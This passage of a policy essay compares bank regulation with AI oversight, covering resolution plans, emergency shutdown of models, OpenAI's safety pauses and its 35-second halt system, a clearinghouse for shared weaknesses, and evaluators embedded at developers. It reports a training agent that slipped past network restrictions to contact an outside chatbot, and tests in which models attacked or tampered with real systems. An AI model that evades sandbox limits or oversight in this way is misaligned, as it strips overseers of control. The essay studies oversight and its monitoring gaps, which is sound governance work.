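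Lawmakers can prepare for these disputes by stating in the law whether the agency must estimate likelihood and weigh costs, which Dodd-Frank left open to argument. They can also collect evidence before giving an agency stronger powers. California will publish yearly summaries of incident reports from 2027 and New York from 2028. Ball and Ramakrishnan likewise think reducing uncertainty is a central purpose of regulation at this stage. But a few years of reports on rare events will not show how likely those events are, so a law that requires proof of likelihood could prevent designation until after a disaster.

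### Harm from a successful developer

A bank mainly endangers others when it gets into financial trouble, even if the reckless lending that caused the trouble began while it was thriving. Profits that it keeps as capital therefore make it safer for others.

An AI developer can do great harm while it is financially healthy. A company with record profits and no debt might release a model that helps attackers shut down a power grid, or lose control of AI agents it uses internally. Its profits may even increase the danger by funding more powerful models and attracting more users. This developer would look safe on every financial measure that regulators use to assess a company's distress.

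Dodd-Frank's second ground for designation, which concerns a company's activities, therefore fits AI better than the first, which concerns its distress. An AI law could adapt the terms of the second ground:

| Dodd-Frank's term | What an AI agency could examine |
| --- | --- |
| Nature | Whether agents can take irreversible actions |
| Scale | How many copies run at once, inside and outside the company |
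| Concentration | What share of hospitals or banks depends on the developer |
| Interconnectedness | Which systems and other agents its agents can affect |
| Mix | Whether models that are safe separately become dangerous together |

Under this approach, the 400 copies matter because there are many of them and they can change the code of the next large model, while their training compute is almost irrelevant.

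An agency relying on the second ground would still need evidence. The MetLife ruling did not test that ground, but a court would probably still expect the agency to explain how the activities could cause serious damage. The agency could do so by showing what the agents can do, for instance in a copy of their working environment, without having to predict the developer's bankruptcy.

The first ground does apply to a developer whose sudden failure would cut off users who depend on it. Suppose the developer of model A spends $1 billion a month more than it earns and has $9 billion in cash. If investors stop funding it, its cash will run out in nine months. If it then shuts down before the hospitals find a replacement, 30,000 scans a day will go unread, even though the model works perfectly. An agency should examine such a developer's debts, cash and reliance on new funding, much as a bank supervisor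 would, and check how quickly users could switch. It should also monitor the finances of other powerful developers, because a company running out of money may cut back on testing and security.

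## Shutdown plans and the missing lender of last resort

If an AI developer ran out of money, it could stop serving its users overnight, much as a failing bank can stop making payments. Since 2008, regulators have required large banks to plan for their own failure, so that owners can lose their money while customers keep the services they need.

### What happens when a large bank fails

A resolution plan, or "living will", describes how the authorities could restructure or wind up a bank without interrupting payments and other essential services. It lists those services and the companies, contracts, staff and computer systems that support them. Writing the plan can reveal obstacles early, such as a payments business that depends on a foreign subsidiary's software.

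Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of assets. It paid for them with $50 billion of capital, $80 billion of bonds that the authorities can convert into shares, and $870 billion of deposits and other debt. It then loses $60 billion. In outline, the steps are:

1. As the losses mount, the bank tries to raise capital or sell businesses. While it is solvent but short of cash, the central bank can lend to it against collateral, acting as a "lender of last resort".
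2. If that fails, the authorities take control, usually over a weekend. Shareholders lose their $50 billion and the bondholders absorb the other $10 billion.
3. The authorities convert the remaining $70 billion of bonds into shares. The bank reopens on Monday with $940 billion of assets and $70 billion of capital, and no depositor has lost anything.
4. The bank borrows whatever cash it still needs, from the central bank or a public fund if nobody else will lend. New managers then sell or close the weak parts.

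The fourth step matters because converting bonds brings in no cash. If depositors withdraw $170 billion in the following week and the bank can raise only $100 billion, it needs a $70 billion loan. The terms of reference for the FSB's *Thematic Peer Review on Public Sector Backstop Funding Mechanisms* (2026) describe public money of this kind as temporary and a last resort.

Many countries are not ready to provide it. Of the 19 jurisdictions in the review, only the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Hong Kong fully met the standard, according to Caixin's *FSB评估全球银行危机处置机制 多地获“重大不合规”评级* (2026). The EU's banking union got the second-lowest grade. Colliander (2026), in *EU:s krisfond får underbetyg*, points out that the union's crisis fund has no credit line and that one bank, Nordea, is nine times the fund's size. That comparison exaggerates the problem, since the fund would not have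 to replace everything a bank owns. The missing credit line is more worrying because the fund can run out without one.

### The rescues of 2020 and 2023

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors sold even US government bonds to raise cash, and dealers could not absorb the sales. The Federal Reserve bought about $1.6 trillion of these bonds by late June. It also promised to buy corporate bonds, and companies could borrow much more easily long before it bought any. It eventually bought only about $14 billion, so most of the improvement came from the promise.

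Credit Suisse had a resolution plan and plenty of convertible debt when it failed in March 2023. Customers had been withdrawing money for months, and an emergency credit line of 50 billion Swiss francs from the central bank did not stop them. The Swiss authorities arranged a sale to its rival UBS for 3 billion francs instead of using the plan. The central bank offered much more cash, and the government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. The regulator also wrote off about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's bonds, even though shareholders, who normally lose everything first, received the sale price.

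The government feared that carrying out the plan would set off an international crisis. The FSB later concluded that the plan could have worked, but nobody has tried such a plan on a bank of that size. The FSB still lists converting debt across borders among the hard parts of resolution. A sale may also be harder next time. *Big banks could be sidelined from future rescue deals* (Clancy, 2025) reports the FSB's concern that the largest banks may already be too big to take over another.

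Silicon Valley Bank, whose weakness the stress tests had missed, failed nine days before that sale. Customers had withdrawn $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits. Most deposits exceeded the $250,000 insurance limit, but the US authorities protected all of them, while shareholders lost their investment.

The Federal Reserve also offered other banks loans of up to a year against the face value of their bonds. If a bond with a face value of $100 had fallen to $85, a bank could still borrow $100 against it and pay its depositors without selling the bond at a loss.

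### Did the rescues help or do harm?

The case for these rescues is that the panics stopped. Some of the public support also cost nothing. UBS, for example, gave up the Swiss guarantee within five months without claiming on it.

The case against rescues is moral hazard: people take more risk when they expect somebody else to bear the loss. Suppose lenders think a bank has a 2% chance of failing in a given year and would lose 40% of their money if it did. They need an extra 0.8% in interest to cover the average loss. If they expect the state to cover their losses in three out of four failures, they need only 0.2%. A bank with $95 of debt and $5 of capital then saves 57 cents a year, which raises its owners' profit by more than half if they would otherwise earn $1.

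Both arguments are right, and which one matters more depends on whom the state rescues. Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders got nothing, so its failure gave other owners little reason to gamble. Large depositors learned that they may not need to choose a bank carefully. But few companies can judge the health of the bank that handles their payroll, and fear of losing money does more to make them withdraw their deposits sooner than to improve their judgment.

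Resolution plans try to avoid the choice by saving the bank's services but not its owners. An AI plan would need the same aim.

### How OpenAI stopped its own models

Mehta's counterpart to the living will is a plan for retiring a dangerous model or shutting it down in an emergency. As with banks, writing the plan would reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis. Some developers had promised in their policies to pause, but Mehta notes that Anthropic replaced its own promise with safety roadmaps and risk reports in 2026.

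OpenAI paused development in August 2026 under a policy that committed it to do so if a model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. It had decided that Astra, then unreleased, posed that risk. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the company's first pause for safety reasons.

On September 20, an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after the check began.

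The company then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company said it would confirm that it had closed the gap and then attack the system again to look for other gaps. The pause ended on October 1.

OpenAI now has a faster way to stop a model, which it describes in *Control Room*. A central system connected to every research job that runs a model halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function.

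With this system, the September agent could still have run for almost 19 minutes, because 18 minutes passed before anyone looked at the alert. That is much better than nearly three hours, but most of the remaining delay comes from detecting the problem and deciding what to do.

The 35-second limit also applies only to research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets different safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Stopping an experiment mainly delays the developer, whereas stopping a released model can leave its users unable to work.

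A safeguard that is sensible in research could be dangerous in a hospital. If Control Room itself breaks down, the research models stop. A hospital with the same arrangement would lose its model whenever the control system failed. If that system worked 99.9% of the time, the hospital would be without its model for almost nine hours a year.

### What a halt does to users

On December 11, 2024, an internal change disrupted all of OpenAI's services for more than four hours, so a customer whose fallback was another OpenAI model could have lost both models. A safety halt could last much longer than that outage, since OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted 11 days and two weeks.

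Suppose a benefits agency receives 50,000 claims a day and a model processes them all. If the agency loses the model for ten working days and its staff can process 10,000 claims a day, it builds up a backlog of 400,000. Once the model returns, staff and model together can process 60,000 a day, so clearing the backlog takes another 40 working days.

A bank has a different problem if the halt comes in the middle of a task. Suppose an agent has made 6,000 of 10,000 supplier payments when its output stops. If the bank restarts the whole batch with another model, it will pay 6,000 suppliers twice. The bank therefore needs a record, kept outside the model, of which payments went through.

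A partial halt may be enough for a hospital. If hidden instructions are making agents take actions nobody requested, the hospital could disconnect the agents that order drugs but keep using a model that only drafts scan reports for doctors to check. If the fault affects the reports, the hospital has to stop using that model too.

Similarly, OpenAI paused an internal model in July 2026 after monitoring revealed behaviour that earlier tests had missed, then restored limited access (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*).

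A shutdown plan should set out in advance these levels, who may order each one, and how users will switch. Without such a plan, a government might hesitate to halt a model that hospitals depend on, just as it hesitates to let a large bank fail. Developers would then have a reason to make themselves hard to replace.

The person who orders the halt also should not depend on the developer's revenue. OpenAI ordered its own pauses, whereas bank authorities can take control of a bank against its managers' wishes.

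### When the developer collapses

In the earlier example, model A's developer was using up $1 billion of cash a month. The plan has to keep the model running long enough for users to switch, which could cost much less than rescuing the company. Suppose most of the money goes on training new models, and serving hospitals and other critical users costs only $50 million a month. A $300 million reserve that creditors cannot touch would then keep the service running for those users for six months, even if the owners lost everything.

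The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, also need protection. They may be the company's most valuable asset, and a bankruptcy administrator whose duty is to creditors might sell them to the highest bidder. They could also become easier to steal as security staff leave. The plan should therefore name an approved custodian and require the government's consent to any sale.

Software customers often use escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the code and releases it if the supplier fails. Escrow for model weights would create another copy that could be stolen. The developer could encrypt that copy and split the key among three organisations, so that any two could unlock it together but none could alone. To use the weights, the custodian would also need suitable chips and people who know how to run the model.

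### Why nobody can act as AI's central bank

A central bank lends by adding money to a bank's account, so it cannot run out of its own currency. But the Swiss central bank, for example, cannot create dollars, and creating too much money causes inflation. A loan also does not make an insolvent bank solvent, though a government can use money to cover the bank's losses.

Mehta points out that no equivalent tool exists once a misaligned AI system has spread. If thieves make 10,000 copies of a model's weights and the police delete 9,900, the other 100 still work, and whoever holds them can make more. By contrast, if the police recover $9,900 of a stolen $10,000, the victim has 99% of the money back. Nobody can recall a released pathogen either, though vaccines and quarantine can limit the harm.

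A central bank can also stop a run just by promising to lend, because depositors run partly out of fear that others will. But a promise of help does not deter an attacker or stop an AI agent that is already misbehaving.

A public reserve could still calm a rush for fallback models. In the earlier hospital exercise, model A's suspension left 20,000 scans a day unread, and hospitals that booked extra capacity as a precaution raised the number to 26,000. If they had trusted a public reserve to read 20,000 scans a day, they would have had no reason to hoard, and the reserve would have covered the whole shortfall.

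### Partial substitutes

| Substitute | What it could cover | What it could not cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reserve computing capacity | Overload when many users switch models at once | A flaw in every available model |
| Fallback model | The withdrawal of one model or the collapse of its developer | A flaw or a cloud provider that both models share |
| Emergency patching | A flaw in a model that the developer still hosts | Stolen or downloaded copies |
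| Public money | A bankrupt developer's running costs and users' financial losses | Leaked secrets and other irreversible harm |

Spare computing capacity is scarce in ordinary times. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to preserve capacity for existing ones, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

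The chips that developers use for training would be a cheaper reserve. In an emergency, model B's developer could suspend a training run and use its chips to serve A's customers. It would have to agree on a price beforehand and practise the switch, because chips freed from training are not automatically ready to read scans.

A developer can patch a hosted model for every customer within hours, whereas no regulator can repair a thousand banks' loans overnight. But a bad patch spreads just as fast, and the 2024 outage began with a change that OpenAI was rolling out across its systems. A developer could instead send a patch to 1% of users first, then to 10%, 50% and everyone. With an hour of checks between stages, the rollout would take three hours, and attackers could keep using the flaw against users who hadn't yet received the patch.

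These substitutes could create moral hazard of their own. A hospital that expects free emergency capacity has less reason to pay for a fallback or keep enough doctors who can read scans. The reserve's operator could charge hospitals a yearly fee, with a discount for those that pass a switching test, and charge more than the normal price for emergency use. Central banks have long followed similar advice from the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot, who wanted them to lend freely in a panic but at a high interest rate.

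## Who would watch the whole AI system

Someone would have to run such a reserve, and to set its fees they would need to know which hospitals depend on which models. In finance, several kinds of institution share the job of watching the whole system, and the international ones cannot give orders.

### How finance divides the work

In 2008, nobody had an overview of the market for bundled loans, partly because financial authorities shared little of their data, as Danielsson and Uthemann point out. Governments have since strengthened international bodies and created national councils that pool what separate regulators know.

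| Institution | What it sees | What it can order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basel Committee | Yearly figures from the world's largest banks, and each member's rules | Nothing. It writes standards and grades how closely countries follow them |
| Financial Stability Board | Members' figures on banks, funds and other lenders | Nothing. It makes recommendations and publishes reviews |
| National councils | Data from several regulators | The British committee can direct regulators to use certain tools. The American council can designate firms but otherwise mostly recommends |
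| Bank supervisors | A bank's loans, cash and internal documents | Better risk management, lower dividends, fines |

International standards bind a bank only after its own country adopts them. In 2014, the Basel Committee graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", but the EU kept some of its departures from the standards.

Supervisors have the closest view and the strongest powers. Examiners work all year in the offices of the largest American banks. Each team mostly sees one bank, but supervisors sometimes ask several banks the same questions and compare the answers in what they call a horizontal review.

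Access and authority are not enough if nobody uses them in time. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed.

### A stability board for AI

In 2023, Bremmer and Suleyman proposed at least three international bodies for AI, only one of them modelled on a financial institution. This "Geotechnology Stability Board" would look for weaknesses across countries and coordinate the response to a crisis, as the Financial Stability Board does for banks. They also proposed a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI, as the UN's climate panel does for global warming, and an arms-control regime in which a third party would monitor chips and data centres, mainly in the United States and China.

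Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) adds that the UN would convene the scientific panel. The UN General Assembly created such a panel in 2025.

The stability board would monitor the whole AI sector, but it would need far more power than the Financial Stability Board, on which it is modeled. Bremmer and Suleyman want it to be able to take down an extremely dangerous open model, or direct national authorities to do so. The Financial Stability Board found that most of the jurisdictions it reviewed in 2026 fell short of its standard on funding for failing banks, but it could do little more than publish the result.

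Uneven compliance also does more damage in AI than in banking. A capital standard makes most banks safer even if a few countries ignore it. But if 30 countries ban a dangerous model and one hosts the download, people in all 31 can still get it. Bremmer and Suleyman say that AI governance is only as good as the worst-governed country or company. An international board without legal force would therefore be better at passing on warnings than at removing models.

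### A clearinghouse for shared weaknesses

Mehta proposes a national clearinghouse, which would start as a voluntary pilot. In his American version, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau would receive reports and CAISI would assess them. Other countries would run their own, using the same reporting form. It would work in three steps:

1. A developer's test team, a contractor or an independent researcher reports a problem. This could be a dangerous capability, a sign that a model is evading oversight, a security breach, or a hidden flaw such as a backdoor.
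2. The clearinghouse ranks the report by how much damage the model could do, whether anyone has confirmed a compromise, and whether other developers have the same problem.
3. It sends the report to one of four expert teams, which cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each team has a plan ready, such as cutting the model off from the network, and can take the worst cases to the National Security Council.

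The scheme is macroprudential because the clearinghouse would look for the same problem at other developers. It would raise an alarm if one type of jailbreak worked at two or more developers within a set period, or if several developers crossed a danger threshold at about the same time. It would also track what developers share, including base models, training data, cloud providers, test suites and employees who move between them.

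A recent case shows why test suites belong on that list. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same outside partner had built all the tests in which Anthropic's models attacked or tampered with real systems. The publication had already traced breaches at three developers to one vendor in the summer. A clearinghouse that received prompt reports could have warned the vendor's other customers after the second breach.

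Pooling reports can save a lot of time. Suppose five developers share a weakness, and each independently has a 20% chance of finding it in any given week. A developer working alone would take five weeks on average to find it. If whoever finds it first tells the rest, they all know after about a week and a half on average.

Mehta's alarm would be slower if it required a second report. In this example, there is a 67% chance that at least one developer finds the weakness in the first week, but only a 26% chance that at least two do. The clearinghouse should instead try the first reported attack on every developer's models, which would require access to all of those models.

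Neither agency in Mehta's plan has the power to demand reports. He also concedes that the data for measuring links between developers do not exist yet, and that the equivalent data for banking took decades to build.

### An industry body under government supervision

American stockbrokers partly regulate themselves. They fund a private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which inspects them and can expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body for frontier AI. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) explains that developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

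The main argument for an industry body is that if a developer spends longer on safety, it releases its model later and loses customers to competitors, so each developer waits for the others to go first. Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that such a body could set rules that bind every developer and use industry money to pay experts what they would earn at a developer.

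The Cato Institute doubts that an industry-run AI regulator would stay industry-run for long. In 1934, Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, and an early SEC chairman said the government would keep its shotgun "behind the door". In 1975, Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules and penalties. Cato expects the same in AI, because a private body that can block a model's release is using a power that belongs to the government. It expects courts to want a public agency to review such decisions, which would bring back the delays that self-regulation is supposed to avoid. An appeals court has already found that FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, probably cannot use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC reviews the decision.

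Cato would prefer several specialised private bodies, each under an existing agency. For example, a cybersecurity body might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and a biology body to the health department. The government would keep the power to impose penalties and bans.

Splitting oversight among bodies that each cover one kind of danger would suit the constitution better than it would suit macroprudential oversight. Each body would see many developers, but perhaps nobody would consider models that are dangerous only in combination, such as one with knowledge of pathogens and another that is a skilled agent. AIG fell into a similar gap between its regulators. Cato would have CAISI brief all the bodies and set minimum standards. CAISI could close the gap if it also had to combine the bodies' findings.

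A single industry body would be better placed to find flaws that several models share. FINRA combines trading data from many exchanges to catch manipulation that no single exchange could detect. But Hassabis's plan centres on testing each model before its release, so the body would need an explicit duty to compare results across models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Tests just before release also come too late for some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development.

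In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to that of its own staff (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It had compared such evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

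METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

Bank examiners keep nearly all their findings secret, so secrecy alone does not invalidate the comparison. But examiners can order a bank to change, whereas METR relies mainly on publicity, which redactions weaken. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close socially to the people it evaluates, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. More money could fix the staffing, but the lack of authority is harder to fix because Anthropic can dismiss METR, which a bank cannot do to its supervisor.

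OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research gives the terms of its agreement in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce does the same in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) describes the other two agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
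| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models undermine their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, unpaid, and no publishing about internal-only models |
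| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such assessments yet and that it expects to deepen the assessments. The ban on publishing about internal-only models is a serious limit, since Mehta would cover those models first.

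These assessors look at one company at a time, with the partial exception of METR, which works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR has also studied four developers in a single exercise. That exercise is the nearest thing in AI to a horizontal review, but it depended on the companies' cooperation, and a developer that expected to compare badly could decline to take part in the next one.

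Signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters (December 2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies have until December 31 to hire auditors, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The auditors may therefore start work before they know what to check. If each company hires its own auditor, someone also has to compare the six sets of findings.

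Each of the three bills in Congress proposes a regulator that would be well suited to that job. The SAFE AI Act's embedded government evaluators would also have the authority that METR lacks, and evaluators embedded at several developers could run horizontal reviews. Whether they did would depend on their instructions, since a regulator with staff in every company could still write a separate report on each.

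### Rare crises and false alarms

Danielsson and Uthemann contrast the supervision of single banks, which has plenty of data, with financial crises, which are rare and differ from one another. This suggests that watching the whole system is much harder than watching one firm. They wrote about AI tools for financial regulators, but most of their reasons also apply to human officials, who often learn which data mattered only after a crisis. In 2008, one crucial detail was that banks had kept the safest and riskiest slices of bundled mortgages, and their risk models for those slices were extremely poor.

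Firms also adapt to new rules, so a warning sign that worked in the last crisis may not work in the next. Anyone who watches for every possible danger will get many false alarms. Suppose a clearinghouse receives 1,000 reports a year, of which ten describe a weakness that several developers share. If its screening flags 90% of those ten and 5% of the rest, it raises about 59 alarms, of which about 50 are false.

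AI regulators have one advantage over financial regulators, because a clearinghouse can repeat a reported attack on copies of several developers' models, while nobody can rerun a bank panic to see whether a suspected weakness matters. If that test confirmed all nine real cases and dismissed nine-tenths of the false alarms, only five false alarms would remain.

Even the oversight of single AI firms lacks the settled methods that bank supervisors have. Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no established science of testing frontier models, and that certifying one version gives little assurance about a system that keeps changing. The gap in difficulty between overseeing single firms and overseeing the whole system is therefore smaller in AI, mainly because overseeing single firms, the easier task, is harder than it is in banking.

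Regulators can do some useful work without forecasting a crisis. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, suggests that financial authorities record which AI models firms use, where the models run and what they are used for, along with major updates, incidents and signs that many firms rely on the same vendor. With such a record, a health regulator could have seen that every hospital had named model B as its fallback, even without knowing what might put model A out of action.

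### Capture by industry and abuse by the state

A body that knows this much about a few powerful companies could end up serving their interests. Companies lobby, hire former officials and influence the wording of rules. Mehta suggests a waiting period before officials may join a developer, public records of private meetings, and enough in-house experts to check developers' claims.

Funding can also lead to capture. Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit rating agencies, which collected fees from the issuers of the bonds they rated and which lost public trust in 2008. They would let developers pay for shared testing equipment, but not for defining what counts as safe.

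Expertise is harder to separate from the industry. Mehta would let developers' employees rotate through his expert teams, as long as they step aside when their own employer is involved. That works when a flaw affects one company. But if the same flaw affects all five major developers, all of those employees have to step aside just when the teams need them most. The teams would need enough academics and government experts to work without them.

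The state could also misuse the clearinghouse. Mehta warns that officials might use safety reports to spy on developers' capabilities, demand backdoors, or punish a company that has fallen out of favour. His choice of agency adds to the risk of punishment, because a bureau that controls exports can easily hurt a developer with foreign customers. His safeguards include legal limits on how officials may use the reports, a ban on collecting model weights or users' data, an oversight board, appeals to a court, and automatic expiry unless legislators renew the scheme.

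Safeguards against abuse by the state can increase the industry's influence, and vice versa. An expiry date stops a hostile government from inheriting a permanent scheme, but it also lets developers time their lobbying to end it. Giving developers seats on the oversight board could restrain officials or help the industry capture them. Limiting developers to a fixed minority of seats, and keeping core reporting duties in force if the legislature misses the renewal deadline, would reduce the industry's advantage but somewhat weaken protection from the state.

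Foreign spies and criminals would be interested in the clearinghouse too, since it would hold details of unfixed weaknesses at every major developer. METR has already had two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The clearinghouse could limit the damage from a theft by leaving working attack code with the developer that found it, sending its own staff there to run the tests, and keeping only a short description in its central records.
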